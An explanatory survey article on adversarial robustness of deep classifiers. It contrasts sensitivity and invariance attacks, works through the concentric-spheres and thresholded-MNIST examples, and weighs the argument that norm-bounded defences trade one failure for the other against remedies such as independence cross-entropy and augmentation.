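# Sensitivity attacks and invariance attacks on deep networks, and whether metric learning can defend against both

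## How a classifier can be too sensitive or too invariant

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most work on the subject deals with sensitivity attacks on image classifiers, in which a change too slight for a viewer to notice changes the model's answer. An invariance attack exploits the opposite failure. It turns the picture into a picture of something else, but the model's answer stays the same.

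The best-known sensitivity attack comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They changed each pixel in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the network no longer labelled it a panda. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an invariance attack, in which changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a network that is too invariant still labels it a 3.

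### Classifiers, oracles and distances

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of C classes. For an image, x is the list of pixel values. Deep networks compute f in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each class, and f returns the class with the highest score. The vector one layer earlier usually serves as the input's embedding, which is its position in a learned space. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022) build their defence on such embeddings. They use a triplet loss to train the network to place related inputs closer together than unrelated ones.

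We need a source of true labels, called the oracle O, to tell whether the classifier f is wrong. For images, the oracle is in practice a group of people. Tramèr and colleagues let it return either one of the C classes or ⊥, which marks an input with no valid label, such as a scribble that isn't a digit. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input x′ made so that f(x′) ≠ O(x′). Checking this condition requires asking people about every candidate image, so researchers usually limit the size of the change to the original image instead and assume that a small enough change doesn't alter the true label.

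Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three common measures of the size of a change to an image, called L_p norms. L_0 counts the pixels that differ, L_2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L_∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the measure. MNIST, for example, is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Switching 20 pixels of a digit from one extreme to the other has an L_0 size of 20, an L_2 size of about 4.5 and an L_∞ size of 1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives sizes of 784, 2.8 and 0.1. The 20-pixel change is much smaller under L_0 but larger under L_2 and L_∞. Carlini and Wagner warned that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

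Whatever the norm, the radius ε is the largest size allowed, and the inputs within ε of x form a ball around it.

### Attacks and defences inside a radius

Finding a sensitivity attack is a search for a point in that ball where the network does badly. The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on input x with label y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss. An attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does so in a single step:

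x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction, so the change has an L_∞ size of ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step with a smaller step size. After each step, if the point has left the ball, PGD moves it back to the nearest point inside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from many random points in the ball and repeatedly reached similar loss values. They took this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

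Their defence is adversarial training, which they wrote as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the change δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that maximises J(θ, x + δ, y). The outer problem is to choose θ to minimise the average of these worst cases. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version with FGSM, generating new attacks as the network changed, and the error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Both procedures keep the label y after the attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues compared to a labeller who "copies labels from nearby points". If people would give x + δ a new label, both procedures train the network to give the wrong answer.

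Adversarial training offers evidence of robustness to the attacks someone has tried, whereas a certified defence proves that the prediction cannot change within a stated radius of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives such a proof for a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the original classifier predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier was correct and provably constant within an L_2 radius of 0.5 on 49% of test images. The proof shows that f is constant over this ball, but not whether O is.

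Researchers usually evaluate both kinds of defence by the robust error, the share of inputs for which the prediction differs from y, either on the original input or after some change within ε.

### The two definitions

Tramèr and colleagues define both attacks as starting from an input x that the classifier labels correctly. Ovalle and colleagues later adopted both definitions.

| Condition | Sensitivity attack | Invariance attack |
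|---|---|---|
| Starting input | O(x) = f(x) = y | O(x) = f(x) = y |
| Prediction | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | f(x′) = f(x) |
| True label | none stated; O(x′) = O(x) assumed | O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥ |
| Size of change | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε | ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε |

The requirement on the starting input rules out mistakes the classifier was already making. The conditions on the prediction are opposites. The row for the true label is not symmetric, because the sensitivity definition omits the oracle and relies on the radius ε to keep the label fixed. If every change within ε does preserve the label, the two failures cannot overlap, because an invariance attack then needs a change larger than ε. Otherwise, a single ε-ball can contain both, and some points counted as sensitivity attacks may be ones where the classifier was right to change its answer.

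The condition O(x′) ≠ ⊥ requires the altered input to be a proper member of another class, which excludes images that have merely been destroyed. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studies such images. Its attack makes the change larger than some bound, where the usual definitions require it to be smaller, and keeps the prediction correct while the object turns into coloured noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attacked network kept every original label at an L_2 distance of 16. A second network, used as a rough stand-in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of the same images. This is also a kind of excessive invariance, but where people would answer "nothing in particular", there is no new label that the model should have given.

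Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance attacks in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* without an upper bound on their size, which was added later. They wanted to map everything a network ignores, however large the change to the input. Their definition requires x and x′ to produce the same output at some chosen stage of the network, which may be an inner layer, the logits or the final answer. This requirement is strict at the earlier stages. They built ImageNet pictures that visibly showed different classes but for which a network returned identical probabilities across all 1,000 classes.

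Tramèr and colleagues consider only the network's final answer, so an invariance attack would be easy without a limit on the size of the change. Given an image of an 8, an attacker could use any ordinary digit that the network mistakes for an 8. A network that gets 99% of 10,000 test images right misclassifies 100, and each of those images would count as a successful invariance attack on every correctly classified image of the class it was mistaken for. A bound on the change requires x′ to stay close to x.

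Without a radius ε, the distinction between the two attacks depends entirely on the starting image, as Jacobsen and colleagues pointed out in the same 2018 paper. Suppose people read x′ as an 8 and the network reads it as a 3. Compared with a normal 8, x′ has the same true label but a different prediction, so it is a sensitivity attack. Compared with a normal 3, it has the same prediction but a different true label, so the same mistake is an invariance attack. A radius settles which description applies only when one of the starting images lies within ε of x′ and the other does not.

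### Other names for the same pair

The vocabulary varies between fields. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use the terms perturbation-based and invariance-based adversarial examples. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, use terms from statistics. If the starting class counts as positive, a sensitivity attack produces a false negative, or Type II error, and an invariance attack produces a false positive, or Type I error. Their Type I attack requires a significant change to the input and does not confine it to a small radius. For graphs, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, use "over-robustness" for predictions that stay the same even after the graph's meaning has changed.

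Work on language has used the terms "over-sensitive" and "over-stable". In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) prefer "fickle" and "obstinate", and replace the L_p ball with a list of permitted word substitutions. In one of their examples, two questions both ask for the difference between analog and digital systems, and BERT, a language network, classifies them as duplicates with 92.2% confidence. When "digitized" replaces "digital" in one question, BERT no longer classifies them as duplicates, which is a fickle error. When "sameness" replaces "difference" instead, BERT still classifies them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence, which is an obstinate error.

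### Two spheres and ten ignored coordinates

Tang and colleagues give a simple reason why one classifier can be both too sensitive and too invariant. Suppose the oracle labels points by their first and second features, while a classifier has learned to use the first and third, which work equally well on the training data. The classifier is too sensitive to the third feature, since moving a point along it changes the prediction even though the true label stays the same. It is also too invariant to the second feature, so it doesn't respond when a move along that feature changes the true label.

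*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a task that allows an exact calculation. The data are points on two concentric spheres, here in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3 (the second is arbitrary, according to the paper). To draw a point, one samples 500 numbers from a normal distribution and rescales the vector to one of the two lengths. The classifier must tell which sphere the point came from. The oracle is the length of the vector, so labelling needs no human judgement. A point's label changes whenever it moves from one radius to the other, but not when it is rotated.

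A network can have very low test error on this task and still be vulnerable to small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but a gradient search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) study a classifier with a known defect, which is that it ignores the last 10 coordinates. It measures the length of the first 490 and labels a point "outer" if the measured length exceeds a threshold b. They set b halfway between the largest measured length among inner training points and the smallest among outer ones. Since a measured length never exceeds the true length, b can be at most 1.15.

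The ten ignored coordinates typically hold 10/500, or 2%, of a point's squared length. A typical inner point therefore has a measured length of √0.98 ≈ 0.990, well below the threshold b = 1.15, and a typical outer point has 1.3 × √0.98 ≈ 1.287, well above it. An outer point is misclassified only if the ignored coordinates hold more than about 22% of its squared length. This happens for fewer than one random point in a billion billion, so no ordinary test would reveal the defect.

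An attacker can reach those points directly. Both attacks in the 2019 paper produce a point on one of the two spheres, so its true label is certain.

| Point | Length in 490 used coordinates | Length in 10 ignored coordinates | Whole length | L_2 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical outer point | 1.287 | 0.184 | 1.3 | |
| After sensitivity attack | just under 1.15 | 0.606 | 1.3 | 0.44 |
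| Typical inner point | 0.990 | 0.141 | 1 | |
| After invariance attack | 0.990 | 0.843 | 1.3 | 0.70 |

The sensitivity attack starts from a point on the outer sphere, shrinks the coordinates the classifier uses until their length drops below the threshold b, then stretches the ignored ones until the whole length is 1.3 again. The point is still on the outer sphere, but the classifier now labels it "inner". The used part changes by 0.137 and the ignored part by 0.422, and since these changes are at right angles, the total change is √(0.137² + 0.422²) ≈ 0.44. A lower threshold requires a larger total change, about 0.50 at b = 1.12.

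The invariance attack starts at a point on the inner sphere and changes only the coordinates the classifier ignores, so the classifier's output cannot change. To bring the point's total length to 1.3, the attack must increase the length of the ignored part from 0.141 to √(1.69 − 0.98) ≈ 0.843, a change of 0.70. The point now belongs to the outer class, but the classifier still labels it "inner".

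If b is greater than 1, neither attack works from the other sphere. A sensitivity attack from the inner sphere fails because the point must stay on that sphere, where its whole length is 1 and its measured length therefore can't exceed b. An invariance attack from the outer sphere would have to end on the inner sphere with a measured length above b, which is impossible for the same reason. Someone who tested only inner points with sensitivity attacks, or only outer points with invariance attacks, would therefore find no errors in this classifier.

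Both successful attacks end in the same region, the part of the outer sphere where the measured length is under b. The last point in the table is an example of both attacks. It lies 0.70 from the inner point it came from, and 0.72 from a typical outer point that has the same direction in the used coordinates and in the ignored ones. The size of a move is also a poor guide here to whether the true class changes. The sensitivity attack moves a point by 0.44 without changing its true class, while a move of 0.3 straight towards the centre would change it.

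Training can produce such a defect unintentionally. Tang and colleagues trained a network with 90 hidden units on spheres in 100 dimensions, using 64 million samples, and its test error was below one in 10,000. With 90 units, the network could respond to at most 90 directions. Increasing the ten coordinates it missed moved points from the inner sphere towards the outer one without changing the output.

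### The constant classifier

A classifier that returns the same class for every input is the limiting case of invariance. No sensitivity attack can fool it, because f(x′) ≠ f(x) never holds. But every invariance attack succeeds, because changing a correctly classified input until the oracle assigns another class makes the prediction wrong. Tang and colleagues used this function to argue that work on sensitivity attacks alone could not lead to a good classifier. Jacobsen and colleagues similarly concluded in 2019 that the familiar tradeoff between accuracy and robustness leaves out invariance, which needs to be controlled separately.

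The constant classifier is easy to detect because its accuracy is poor. With ten equally common classes, it is right one time in ten, and its robust error, which also counts mistakes on unaltered inputs, is 90%. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) describes a version that is harder to detect, a network that solves graph problems accurately but ignores any extra piece attached to the graph. It gets a perfect score on tests that attach only irrelevant pieces, and its accuracy on unaltered graphs does not suffer. But when an attached piece changes the solution, the network still returns the old answer.

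## The view that defences built on a fixed norm must trade one failure for the other

The classifiers described so far became too invariant by accident or by construction. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the standard defence against sensitivity attacks systematically produces the same fault, because it relies on a distance that doesn't match human judgement. In their view, no radius prevents both kinds of attack, since a small one leaves room for sensitivity attacks and a large one creates vulnerability to invariance attacks.

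The defence they criticise, training against the worst change in a norm ball, is still the usual one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as the dominant paradigm. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) scores networks on CIFAR images with the same L_∞ radius, 8/255 (about 0.031), for every image. As is usual, it does not check how the oracle would label the changed images.

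### Distances that disagree with the oracle

A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs that share x's true label lie closer to x than any input with a different label. In symbols, dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x). The definition applies to any measure of similarity, including the L_p norms.

Few simple distances could meet this requirement. The L_2 norm fails it on the two concentric spheres, where a point on the outer sphere is 2.6 away from the opposite point, which has the same label, but only 0.3 away from the inner sphere. L_p norms also fail it on images. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is almost invisible to people but can produce a large L_p distance, while removing a few important edges can change what people see at a small L_p distance.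 *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already concluded that closeness in an L_p norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) uses the term "misalignment problem" for a similar condition in a dataset, where a sample lies closer to a sample from another class than to one from its own.

Misalignment matters when a defence uses the distance to decide which changes the classifier should ignore. It does no harm by itself, since a classifier need not use the distance at all.

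### The argument from both sides of ε*(x)

For an input x with true label y, Tramèr and colleagues define

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a valid member of another class, and let x₂ be the input that this change produces. If the norm is misaligned at x, some input x₁ has the same label as x but lies farther from x than x₂ is. The defender has to choose a radius ε.

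Suppose ε is at most ε*(x). A model that meets the defence's goal at x returns y everywhere in the ball, but x₁ lies outside the ball, where the defence does not constrain the model's answer. The model might therefore misclassify x₁, even though its true label is still y. An attacker who can make changes larger than ε without changing the true label may still succeed with a sensitivity attack.

Suppose instead that ε is larger than ε*(x). The ball now contains x₂. A model that meets the defence's goal at x must return y for x₂ as well, but people give x₂ a different label, so x₂ is an invariance attack. (Strictly, this conflict begins at ε*(x) itself, because the ball includes its edge.)

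On the spheres, ε*(x) is 0.3 for every point. Training with a radius of 0.1 gives no protection against harmless rotations that move a point farther than 0.1. With a radius of 0.35, the ball around an outer point includes part of the inner sphere, so the defence requires the network to label those inner points "outer".

At a radius above ε*(x), a model that achieves the goal will make an invariance error, but at a smaller radius it only might make a sensitivity error. On the spheres, a classifier that measures the full length of the vector and puts its threshold at 1.15 makes neither mistake, and it is constant within 0.15 of every data point. A classifier identical to the oracle would make neither mistake on any task. The argument therefore shows that low robust error at some radius cannot guarantee a good classifier, but it doesn't rule one out.

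Defences usually apply one ε to a whole dataset, but ε*(x) varies between inputs, so the same ε can be too small for one image and too large for another. In their 2019 experiments on digits, Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of classes easier to attack than others and warned that it may be hard to set a consistent radius for all the data.

### A classifier that rounds its pixels

Jacobsen and colleagues give a simple example of a classifier on the wrong side of ε*(x). Before an MNIST image reaches the network, a preprocessing step sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. This reduces accuracy only slightly, since almost all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1. It also makes the classifier highly robust in the L_∞ norm. A change of 0.4 cannot move a black pixel at 0 or a white pixel at 1 across the threshold, so for most images the network receives the same input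 as before.

The same property makes invariance attacks trivial. To turn a 1 into a 4, an attacker can dim the existing white strokes to 0.51 and paint the missing ones at 0.49. A person sees a grey 4 with strokes of nearly equal brightness. Thresholding restores the existing strokes to 1 and sets the added ones to 0, so the network receives the original image of a 1. No pixel has changed by more than 0.49, and the attack works whatever network follows the threshold.

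The classifier can still be too sensitive to other changes. Shifting a digit sideways by a few pixels switches some pixels from black to white, an L_∞ change close to 1. People still read the same digit, but the thresholded image is different, and robustness within 0.49 does not guarantee that the network will give it the same label.

### Why an over-robust model can still score well

One might expect a model to lose test accuracy if a defence makes it miss changes that alter an input's correct label. Tramèr and colleagues ask separately whether such an over-robust model can fit its training data and whether it can then do well on test data.

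The first depends on how far apart the classes are in the dataset. A model can be constant on the balls around two differently labelled images only if the balls don't overlap, so the images must be more than 2ε apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these gaps in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* and found that the closest two MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart in the L_∞ norm. A radius of 0.3 therefore causes no conflict in the training set, and a radius of 0.4 causes one only for pairs less than 0.8 apart.

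These gaps are measured on the images in the dataset, whereas ε*(x) depends on every image that people could label. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the dataset may lack grey or oddly drawn digits that people would easily read, however many samples one collects. An over-robust model can misclassify all of these missing digits without making any training errors.

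Tramèr and colleagues argue that good test results can be explained only if the data contain features that predict the label and change little when the input changes a lot, but that people don't use to decide the label. A good fit to the training data is not enough to explain them. One of their examples is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number should be of little use for telling whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts the class 8 fairly well, and L_∞ changes of 0.4 hardly affect it.

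They make the idea precise with an artificial task. Each input has a hidden class z, equally likely to be −1 or +1, and d + 2 features:

- x₁ = z/2.
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- x₃ to x_{d+2} are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

The oracle is O(x) = sign(x₁), so the first feature alone determines the true label. The constant k > 1 controls how well the other features predict the label. For inputs in general, k is large. At k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

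The people who collect a dataset remove unusual cases, so it varies less than the world it comes from. The model represents this by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. The first feature stays the same, but the others become much more closely tied to the class. Labellers also make occasional mistakes, so each recorded label is wrong with a small probability δ.

With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the class with probability (1 + 1/1.1)/2, or about 95.5%, so a classifier could do well with the rival rule sign(x₂). The rule is also very robust, because x₂ is always −1 or +1 and a change of 0.99 cannot flip its sign. But x₁ is always −0.5 or +0.5, so any change above 0.5 can flip the oracle's label. For an input with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, both rules return +1. Lowering x₁ by 0.6 makes it −0.1, which changes the true label to −1, while sign(x₂) is still +1. This is an invariance attack of size 0.6, well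 within the radius where the rival rule is robust.

The paper's lemma gives the accuracy of sign(x₂) as above 1 − α/2, which is 95% here, but the proof leaves out the label noise. A wrong label usually turns a correct answer into an apparent error, and occasionally does the reverse. The exact accuracy against the recorded labels is

(1 + 1/(1 + α))/2 − δ/(1 + α)

If 1% of labels are wrong, this is 94.5% instead of 95.5%. The printed bound fails once δ reaches α²/2, which is 0.5% in this example. The correction is small and does not affect the argument.

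The next table compares the two rules at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The values follow directly from the definitions.

| Measure | sign(x₁), the oracle's rule | sign(x₂), the rival rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs, by recorded label | 99% | 94.5% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.4, by recorded label | 99% | 94.5% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.99, by recorded label | 0% | 94.5% |
| Worst-case agreement with the oracle at ε = 0.99 | 100% | 0% |

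At a radius of 0.99, the oracle's own rule gets the lowest possible score on the usual robust accuracy, which counts every correct change of answer as an error. Training that minimises robust error at this radius would therefore select the rival rule. Gosch and colleagues make a related point about graphs, where two classifiers can have the same adversarial robustness even though one has learned a better decision boundary. Measuring over-robustness can distinguish them.

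Tramèr and colleagues also use the task to explain excessive sensitivity. Each feature from x₃ onwards reveals very little about the class, but at α = 0.1 the sign of their sum matches the class about 83% of the time. An attacker can flip the sign of the sum's average by moving each feature by 2/√d, which is only 0.02 when d is 10,000. According to a second lemma, the most accurate classifier on the dataset relies on these features and therefore fails under these small changes.

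This second lemma doesn't follow from the task as printed. The recorded label depends on the input only through x₁, so the most accurate rule is sign(x₁), which withstands every change below 0.5. The paper mentions an alternative in which x₁ is hard for certain kinds of classifier to learn, and those classifiers might then rely on the weaker features. The result about sign(x₂) does hold for the task as printed. It shows that an accurate, over-robust rule can exist, but experiments would have to show whether ordinary datasets contain such rules.

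### What the argument proves

The proved part of this view is that if a model is correct at x and constant within a radius larger than ε*(x), an invariance attack on x exists within that radius. This holds for any architecture and training method. It also holds for certified defences, whose certificate then guarantees the wrong answer at x₂.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021) prove in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* that too large a radius can also damage ordinary accuracy. They consider a dataset of two points, one from each class, that are closer together than the radius. The correct classifier has a robust error of 100%, because each point has a differently labelled neighbour within the radius, while a constant classifier has a robust error of 50%. Minimising robust error therefore selects the constant classifier, which misclassifies half the data.

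Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, prove a more general version. They study training that minimises ordinary error plus λ times a penalty for adversarial errors within a radius ε. If every classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error changes its answer within ε of a non-negligible share of inputs, then training with a large enough λ produces a classifier with higher ordinary error. In their example, the data fill two squares, and the best boundary runs between them at a distance of 1 from each. The labels are noisy, so the lowest possible error is 30%. Training with ε up to 1 reached that figure. With a larger ε, the error stayed at 30% when λ was small and could rise only when λ was large enough.

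In these examples, the damage shows up as lower accuracy on ordinary data because the dataset contains points from different classes that are too close together for the chosen radius. The overly-robust features model describes datasets without such points, where accuracy stays high and the damage goes unnoticed.

To avoid the conflict, a defender would need a generous radius that is still below ε*(x) for nearly all images. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, show a limit on how far images can be changed without changing their label, whether the labels come from a classifier or from people. Their theorem covers every class that contains at most half of all possible images. For black-and-white or greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, it implies that fewer than 2.3% of the images in such a class keep their label under every change of up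 to 44 of the 784 pixels.

This result does not put an upper limit on ε*(x). Dai and Gifford count "no label" as a class, so the 44 changed pixels may turn a 3 into a meaningless scribble, whereas ε*(x) requires a valid digit. They also include every image that people would call a 3, many of which would probably be much noisier than anything in MNIST. The theorem does support the weaker claim that a model which agrees with people everywhere cannot be constant in every small ball.

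Tramèr and colleagues go further and claim that "even promoting robustness within conservative bounds causes excessive invariance". Their evidence comes from experiments with altered digits, in which networks trained at small radii agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. The claim does not follow from the two-sided argument, because a robust model can agree with the oracle on every input when ε is below ε*(x). In the artificial task, training with a radius of 0.4 would favour the oracle's rule, whose robust error is 1%, over the rival rule, whose robust error is 5.5%. If the digit results hold, the invariance that training creates must extend beyond the training radius, and choosing ε cautiously would not be enough to prevent it. Replacing the norm with an aligned distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that building one is as hard as solving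 the classification task.

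## The view that the training objective, the data or the radius is at fault

Some researchers accept that robust networks can be too invariant, but they think training is the cause and that fixing it would not require a new distance measure. Different researchers blame the loss, the training images, the use of one radius for every image, or the definition of robust error.

### What cross-entropy leaves unused

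In their 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. For an input with label y, the loss is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives to y. The loss approaches zero as p(y) approaches 1, whichever features the network used. If one feature is enough to predict the training labels, training does little to make the network learn others.

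To find out what a classifier leaves unused, they built a network that discards no information before its last step. Their fully invertible RevNet, F, turns an image of d numbers into a vector of d numbers, and running it backwards recovers the image exactly. The first C entries of the vector are the logits, one for each class, and are called the used variables, z_s. The remaining d − C entries are the unused variables, z_n, which do not affect the classification. The design reduced accuracy only slightly. The network's error on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% and 24.7% for the standard networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

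Their attack, metameric sampling, takes z_s from one image and z̃_n from another, then runs the network backwards:

x_met = F⁻¹(z_s, z̃_n)

The new image has exactly the same logits as the first image, but when the network had been trained with cross-entropy, the new image looked like the second. This method produced ImageNet pictures of different classes to which the network assigned identical probabilities. A standard ResNet-152 cannot run backwards, so 3,000 gradient steps were used to match its logits approximately. The ResNet failed in the same way, which suggests that invertibility was not the cause.

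They also trained a nuisance classifier on only z_n, the variables that the main classifier does not use. On MNIST, it misclassified 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the main classifier, which uses z_s.

### Independence cross-entropy

The proposed remedy is to penalise label information in z_n. Mutual information, I(y; z), measures how much z reveals about the label y. Because F loses nothing, the two sets of variables together contain everything that the image reveals about its label:

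I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n)

The last term is what z_s adds for someone who already knows z_n. Ordinary training raises I(y; z_s) but puts no limit on I(y; z_n). If training also drives I(y; z_n) down to zero, z_s must supply all the information. The independence cross-entropy loss attempts this with a contest between the network, with parameters θ, and the nuisance classifier q, with parameters φ:

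min over θ, max over φ: −log p_θ(y | z_s) + log q_φ(y | z_n)

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The nuisance classifier adjusts φ to raise the second term by predicting the label from z_n, and the network adjusts θ to lower it by removing label information from z_n. Jacobsen and colleagues also add a term that encourages z_s and z_n to be independent.

Their theorem makes three assumptions:

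- Training has removed all label information from z_n.
- The shift from training data to attacked data does not make z_n more informative about the label.
- On the attacked data, z_s reveals no more about the label in combination with z_n than it does alone.

It follows that z_s contains all the label information in the attacked inputs. The printed theorem equates this with the label information in the original data, but the proof does not establish that. An attack that erased all label information from the inputs would satisfy all three assumptions and leave none in z_s. The theorem also does not guarantee correct classification, because z_s could contain the label in a form that the classifier decodes incorrectly.

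The first assumption did not hold on MNIST. After training with the new loss, the nuisance classifier's error rose to 27.7%, but random guessing among ten digits would give about 90%. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, z_n still held at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit. With the new loss, however, metameric sampling changed a digit's style but not which digit it was, and the main classifier's error stayed at 0.38%.

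### shiftMNIST

To test the loss on a harder problem, Jacobsen and colleagues made two versions of MNIST in which the training images contain an easy clue to the label. In one, the position of an added pixel near the left border indicates the class. In the other, each class has its own type of background texture. At test time they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random. The digits stayed the same, so a classifier that had learned their shapes would still do well.

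| Network | Training loss | Error without the pixel code | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network | Cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network | Independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All three networks had training errors below 0.6%. The paper reports improvements of about 38 and 28 percentage points, but these compare the ResNet with an invertible network trained on the new loss. Changing only the loss accounts for 22 points on the pixel code and 14 on the textures.

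These results support the claim that cross-entropy encourages excessive invariance and that another loss can reduce it. They don't show that the other loss removes the tradeoff, because Jacobsen and colleagues did not report robustness to sensitivity attacks. A network that relies on more of the image might also give an attacker more features to exploit.

Objectives designed to remove misleading clues can have a similar fault. Invariant learning trains a network on data from several environments and penalises it for using features whose relation to the label varies between them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *DivIL* that this penalty can also suppress useful features. They define over-invariance as reliance on a subset of the useful features that predicts labels as well as the full set in training but not in testing. In a simulation with eight useful and eight misleading features,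 two standard methods learned some useful features much more weakly than others. Their remedy adds contrastive learning, which compares randomly altered copies of inputs without using labels, and sets part of each resulting vector to zero. It improved results across 12 datasets of graphs, images and text. These tests involved shifts in the data rather than attacks, so they support the diagnosis but do not test the tradeoff.

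### Adding rotated and shifted digits

Another option is to change the training data when they contain a clue that people don't use. In Tramèr and colleagues' artificial task, only the first feature determines the true label. Randomising the other features during training would make them useless as clues, so the classifier would have to rely on the first.

Nobody can list every irrelevant feature of real digits, but small rotations and shifts clearly don't change the label. Tramèr and colleagues therefore trained MNIST networks against an attacker that first rotates and shifts the digit slightly, then adds an L_∞ change of up to ε, with ε ranging from 0 to 0.4. As ε grew, the networks became less robust to the combined attack. This would be expected if the augmented data contain more of the digits that people can read, because a large ball around one digit is then more likely to include a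 digit with a different label.

The augmented networks also agreed with people more often on altered digits whose true label had changed, but those trained at large radii still agreed less often than an undefended network. The test was favourable because the attack that altered the digits uses the same rotations and shifts as the augmentation. Even so, augmentation only reduced the excessive invariance.

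### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues argue that the data allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured this gap in four image collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet classes).

| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual L_∞ radius |
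|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Every gap is more than twice the usual radius, so the balls around images of different classes do not overlap.

We can prove that a good classifier exists by constructing one that returns the class nearest to the input. An image of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a change smaller than r, it is less than r from class y and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still returns y.

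Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy, partly because the networks generalise poorly to new images. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. The gap between training and test accuracy was 50 points for attacked images. They then combined dropout, which switches off random units during training, with TRADES. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked copy. On SVHN, adding dropout raised one such network's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered images and from 54.4% to 62.4% on attacked ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

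But these gaps can be much larger than ε*(x). On MNIST, the proof allows a classifier to keep the original label on every ball of radius 0.3 around the training images. Tramèr and colleagues ran an automated attack at that radius on 100 test digits, and for 21 of them, at least 70% of the people who judged the altered image agreed on a new label. A classifier that kept the old labels would have zero robust error on those 21 digits, yet every invariance attack on them would succeed.

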